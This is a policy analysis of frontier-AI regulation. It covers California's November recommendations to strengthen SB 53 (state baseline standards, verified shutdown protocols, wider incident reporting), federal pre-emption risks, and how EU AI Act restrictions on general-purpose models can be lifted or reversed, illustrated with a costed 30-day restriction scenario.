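The recommendations came out on 18 November. The table is based on the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

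| Subject | SB 53 now | Idea in the September order | November recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers write their own | Outside verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments | The state sets baseline standards for all AI companies |
| Outside testing | Developers describe how they use third parties | Verifiers work on site at large frontier developers | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
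| Shutdown | No requirement | A "kill switch" that outsiders check regularly | Verified shutdown protocols, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Four narrow categories | Include a range of loss-of-control incidents | Wider reporting |
| AI that designs its own successors | No specific rule | Not mentioned | The state can cap its development and use |

Two of these recommendations would change the nature of the law. If the state set the baseline, a developer could no longer escape a safety rule by rewriting its framework. The shutdown power would give California a measure as severe as any the Commission has, and the state could use it on unreleased models. Applying the baseline to all AI companies would also make Kimura's objection more relevant, unless the standards vary with a company's size or the risk its models pose.

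The summary mentions few powers between these standards and a shutdown, and none that would let an agency require a particular safeguard or limit a model to vetted customers. An agency that can either do very little or shut down a product with millions of users will probably do very little, for the reason Ayres and Braithwaite gave about television licences. Legislators could fix this by adding a power to order mitigations, which would also let the state save shutdowns for emergencies.

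Two California laws could support outside verification. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The order requires the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, so a duty to use these organisations could hardly work before then.

None of the November recommendations was law by early December. On 1 December, Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on them and that he would issue another order the following week to let agencies start preparing. He wants the legislature to pass the bills in a special session so they can take effect immediately. But the new legislature takes office on 7 December, and Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, thinks any decision to call a session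 is more likely to fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Without a special session or an urgency clause, a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could block any of these powers through pre-emption. A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject altogether. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

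Attempts to pre-empt state AI laws began before SB 53 passed. President Trump's 2025 spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation, as Government Technology reported, but the Senate voted to remove it. That December, Trump tried again with an executive order. *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), from the Governor of California, called the order a threat to state laws, including those on frontier models. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but this one directed federal lawyers to challenge them in court.

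The incidents of summer 2026 increased interest in federal rules. Trump laid out a self-regulatory safety framework, which companies had begun to adopt by early October, according to Duball. A voluntary framework is unlikely to pre-empt state law, but a statute could. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add requirements on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has also asked the next Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Democrats take over the majority in January, which may make a bare moratorium less likely, but even a strong federal law could prevent California from adding its own requirements.

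The stricter California's measures become, the more exposed they are to legal challenge. A duty to report incidents can easily coexist with federal rules, and SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. A shutdown order, however, would affect customers in every state and possibly federal agencies that rely on the model. That would give the federal government a stronger reason to intervene, and a developer could argue that the order unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce even if Congress had passed no relevant law.

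Bonta's lawsuit may be safer from federal pre-emption, because statutes that pre-empt state rules on a specific subject often leave general consumer protection and nuisance laws in place. If Congress passed such a statute for AI, California could still sue a developer after an incident but might no longer be able to require a framework, an audit or a report beforehand.

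## Lifting measures and undoing their effects

Lifting a measure does not necessarily undo its effects. The Commission could lift a restriction on a model with a one-page decision, but customers who had switched to a rival in the meantime might never come back. By contrast, a company may need years in court to overturn a fine, but it then gets the money back.

Nobody has yet tested the EU's legal routes on a general-purpose model, because the Commission had announced no measures by early December 2026. As written in the law, the routes are clearest for the lightest measures.

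### Leaving the EU's most capable class

Under Article 52(5) of the AI Act, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model that it has designated as having systemic risk. The current text, on the European Commission's website, sets these conditions:

- The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation.
- The provider must wait at least six months after the designation.
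- If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months.

The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess the model, and it has no deadline for answering. Suppose it designates a model on 1 February 2027. The provider can apply on 1 August at the earliest. If the Commission takes three months and keeps the designation, the provider cannot apply again until 1 May 2028, 15 months after the original decision, and may well have replaced the model by then.

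Because the reasons must be new, providers can't repeat the same argument every six months. A mistake in the original decision isn't a ground for reassessment either, so the provider would have to challenge it in court. The most promising new reason is probably progress in other models, since a model can fall behind the frontier without changing.

However, this route is open only to models that the Commission designated under Article 52(4). Most models will probably enter the class by crossing the compute threshold, and their providers can contest the classification only when they notify the Commission. If the Commission rejects their arguments, Article 52 provides no later opportunity to contest it. A provider that notified its model as the Act requires therefore has a less certain way out of the class than one whose model the Commission designated.

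### Restrictions without an end date

Neither Article 93 nor the implementing regulation sets an end date for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, or a test for lifting one. The implementing regulation also has no rules on how interim measures end. The Commission could include an end date in its decision, but it is not required to.

The European Commission can request these measures only "where necessary and appropriate", so a provider that has fixed the problem could still reasonably argue that a restriction is no longer necessary. It could ask the Commission to lift the restriction and challenge a refusal in court.

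If the Commission acts without first hearing a provider, it must review the measure promptly. That review offers less help, because Article 18 of the EU's product safety regulation doesn't specify what the provider has to show (EUR-Lex, 2024).

Other EU laws have clearer rules on when measures end. Interim measures under the DSA can last until the proceedings end or for a fixed, renewable period, according to *Recital 142*. Under the product safety regulation, if the product safety authorities don't ask within four working days for customs to keep holding goods at the border, customs must release them once the importer has met the other formalities.

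According to *Article 99 good administrative practice*, an authority must immediately withdraw or amend a measure on a medical device once the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action and that the device complies with the law. An older EU rule on products in general, which *Article 21 Restrictive measures* reproduces in its British version, contains a similar duty, but Article 18, the provision that the AI Act borrows, does not.

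| Measure | When it ends | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| DSA interim measure | After a set period, unless renewed | The Commission, to keep it |
| Customs hold | After four working days, unless the authorities ask to keep it | The authorities, to keep it |
| Measure against a medical device | When the company shows that it has fixed the problem and complies | The company, to end it |
| AI Act restriction or interim measure | Not stated | Not stated |

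This gap attracted little attention while the Commission was drafting the implementing regulation. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for interim measures to remain available after proceedings open. The institute's seven recommendations did not include an end date.

The Commission has written much more detailed rules on how long it has to fine a company than on how long it can restrict a model. Its draft rules for AI systems have a similar emphasis. They cover access to evidence, the protection of business secrets and the time limits for imposing and collecting fines, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026).

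### Closing and reopening a case

Proceedings under the European Commission's implementing regulation concern fines, so closing them doesn't automatically lift a restriction. Under Article 6, the Commission closes a case by decision if it finds no grounds for a fine. If the case began with a complaint from a downstream provider (a company that builds its own product on the model), the Commission must let that company comment first.

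A restriction under Article 93 or an interim measure could remain in place after the case had closed. The Commission would struggle to defend an interim measure after finding no infringement, since the measure depends on a likely infringement, but the regulation doesn't make it lapse.

The Commission can later reopen the case. Article 6 lists four situations as examples:

- the mitigations under Article 93(3) turn out to be ineffective
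- the provider breaks commitments that the Commission has made binding
- the decision to close relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information
- the model's systemic risks at EU level change significantly

The power to reopen a case lets the Commission accept a reasonable solution without being certain that it will last, but it gives the provider less certainty. If Halvard's new filter persuaded the Commission to close its case and hackers found a way around the filter a year later, the Commission could reopen the case even if Halvard had kept every promise.

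Risks can also fall, so commitments made in March may be unnecessary by December. For AI systems, the AI Office can reopen a case "upon request or on its own initiative" if the facts have materially changed, according to *Article 75b*, which reproduces one of the 2026 amendments. The rules for models don't mention such requests. Halvard could therefore ask the AI Office to reconsider its commitments about a chatbot, but would have to rely on the Commission's goodwill or go to court over commitments about the model inside it.

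### Review by the EU courts

A provider can ask the EU courts to annul any of these decisions. The courts can reduce a fine they find excessive. They can annul all or part of a restriction they find excessive but can't write a milder one, so the Commission would have to decide whether to adopt a new restriction.

A full case can take longer than the model stays in use, so a provider would often care more about getting the measure suspended during the case than about the final ruling. Judges rarely grant such suspensions. Aylo and WebGroup, which run pornography sites, challenged the Commission's decision to designate their services as very large platforms under the DSA. They asked the General Court to suspend some of the resulting duties, including keeping a public, searchable archive of advertisements. The court refused, according to A&L Goodbody's *EU General Courts refuse interim measures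 to suspend DSA obligations*.

An AI provider facing a recall could point to more immediate damage than the cost of an advertising archive. But judges generally believe money can repair financial loss later, and they would weigh that loss against the danger to the public. A provider would have a better chance if it could show that the measure threatened its survival. In practice, this favours small companies over the large ones that SB 53 and the EU's heaviest duties mostly apply to.

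### Relaxing SB 53's requirements

California has no restrictions to lift under SB 53, but the law's requirements can still become lighter. A developer can rewrite its own framework, and the legislature can narrow the law's definitions. A company also no longer has the heavier duties if its revenue in the previous calendar year was $500 million or less, even if its models are as dangerous as before.

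Cal OES controls one further route, which applies only to incident reports. It can accept a federal standard in place of the state's. The text on CounselStack, a legal database, sets out how this works:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal reporting standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
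2. A developer tells Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal standard instead.
3. As long as the developer meets that standard, it counts as complying with California's reporting duty. If it fails to, it violates SB 53.
4. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation. Cal OES must revoke it if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions.

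This is a better way to lift a duty than anything in the EU's rules on restrictions, because SB 53 contains a test both for relaxing the duty and for restoring it. It could also make a voluntary federal standard stricter. If Cal OES designated a voluntary guidance document, a developer that chose to follow it and then failed to comply could owe a penalty in California.

The drawback is that the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California. Cal OES could stop receiving reports from developers that opt in, and its yearly public summary covers only incidents it has reviewed. Revoking the designation would bring in new reports, but it wouldn't give Cal OES the reports that developers had sent to the federal government in the meantime.

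OpenAI could also soon face an injunction under California's older laws. If the Attorney General wins one, the company can later ask the judge to change or end it on the ground that the facts have materially changed.

### What returns when a measure ends

A provider can restore a hosted model within hours, even after it has been offline for a month. The model's market position may be worse, since a month is long enough for a rival to release a better one.

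A developer can't undo the release of downloadable weights. It can later publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it, so imposing or lifting a restriction after the release changes relatively little.

The case for acting on incomplete evidence is strongest just before a developer publishes a model's weights. Delaying publication by a month sets the developer back only a month if the Commission is wrong, whereas a dangerous model remains available permanently once it is published. Interim measures suit this situation if the Commission also finds a likely infringement.

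Downstream companies, which depend on someone else's model, have less protection. Uuk points out that their survival may depend on continued access. Lifting a restriction does not help a company that went bankrupt while it was in force. The institute wants downstream companies to be able to submit evidence during proceedings. At present, only those that made the original complaint have a right to comment before the Commission closes a case.

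Disclosing a secret can't be undone, so the implementing regulation protects companies before disclosure. If the Commission wants to disclose information that a company considers confidential, the company has a week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but it must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information, which gives the company time to go to court.

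Outside advisers who have seen the unredacted file must tell the Commission if they join the provider or one of its competitors within three years of the end of the investigation. In that case they must also assure the Commission that they no longer have access to the documents, though they will still remember some of what they read.

A fine is much easier to undo. If the court cancels it, the Commission returns the money with interest, although the company doesn't recover all of its legal costs or the time its managers spent on the case. The measures that look heaviest are therefore not always the hardest to reverse, since even a €600 million fine can be returned almost entirely, but showing a document to the wrong person can't be undone.

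### A 30-day restriction

Suppose the Commission makes Halvard stop its EU customers from connecting its model to outside tools, and lifts the restriction after 30 days because Halvard has repaired a faulty safeguard. Services that need the tools earn Halvard €3 million a day in the EU, so it loses €90 million. If 5% of that business never returns, it loses another €150,000 a day, or about €55 million over the following year.

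Lindqvist, a small Swedish company, earns €20,000 a day from a bookkeeping agent built on Halvard's model. It can wait or move to another model:

- **Waiting** costs 30 x €20,000, or €600,000.
- **Moving** takes 10 days and €250,000 of engineering work. Including lost sales, it costs 10 x €20,000 + €250,000, or €450,000.

Waiting is cheaper than moving only if the restriction lasts less than 22.5 days. If Lindqvist knew from the start that the restriction would end after 20 days, it would wait and remain Halvard's customer. If it did not know the end date, it would probably move, and after paying for the move it would have little reason to return. The lack of an end date therefore makes the restriction's effects harder to reverse, even if the Commission lifts it quickly.

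| Who | Cost during the 30 days | What returns on day 31 | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halvard | €90 million in sales, plus the repair | The service and most customers | The lost sales, and €55 million over the next year if 5% of the business stays away |
| Lindqvist | €450,000 if it moves, €600,000 if it waits | Access to a model it may no longer want | The money |
| Lindqvist's clients | At least 10 days of doing their own books | The bookkeeping agent | The time |
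| Organisations the model could have attacked | None | Some exposure to attack, less than before the repair | Nothing |

The Commission covers almost none of these losses because it owes damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of EU law. If the restriction was a reasonable mistake, Halvard and Lindqvist bear their own losses.

### Whether measures should be easy to lift

A regulator can impose a restriction on weaker evidence if it expects to be able to lift it soon. Suppose the faulty safeguard could have led to an attack causing €2 billion in damage. A 30-day restriction costs Halvard €145 million, so, counting only Halvard's losses, it is worth imposing if the chance of such an attack is above about 7%. If the restriction lasts 180 days because nobody lifts it, Halvard's lost sales alone come to €540 million, and the chance must be at least 27% to justify it. The extra 150 days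 bring no benefit, because Halvard has already repaired the safeguard.

Officials who expect a measure to be hard to end will probably reserve it for the worst cases. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That caution is sensible for a recall of unlimited length but would be excessive for a two-week limit on a model's access to tools.

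The argument against making restrictions easy to lift is that it invites pressure to lift them. Companies that lose money from a restriction know it affects them and can complain every day, while the people it protects usually don't know that it does. The American government might also press for lifting it. A provider could also offer a quick repair that looks convincing but fails a week later. If the Commission had already lifted the restriction, it would normally have to give the provider another 10 working days to comment before restoring it.

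This is a real danger, but vague rules don't reduce it. The Commission can already lift a restriction whenever it likes, without meeting any published standard. A clear test can be strict even if the decision is quick, and it would help officials refuse premature requests because they could point to what the provider still had to prove.

Interim measures and restrictions that follow an evaluation probably need different rules. An interim measure relies on a first look at the evidence, so it should expire after a month or two unless the Commission gives reasons for renewing it. A restriction that follows an evaluation has better evidence behind it and could stay until the provider shows that its repair works, for instance by passing the test that the model failed. The Commission would then have to lift it promptly. Expiry dates carry a risk, because a necessary measure could lapse while the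 safety unit, which has about 40 people, was busy with other work or while the provider stalled. The Commission could deal with stalling by not counting days toward the expiry date when the provider was late with information.

The Commission could put a review date and a test for lifting the measure into each decision, starting with its first. This would not require an amendment to the AI Act.
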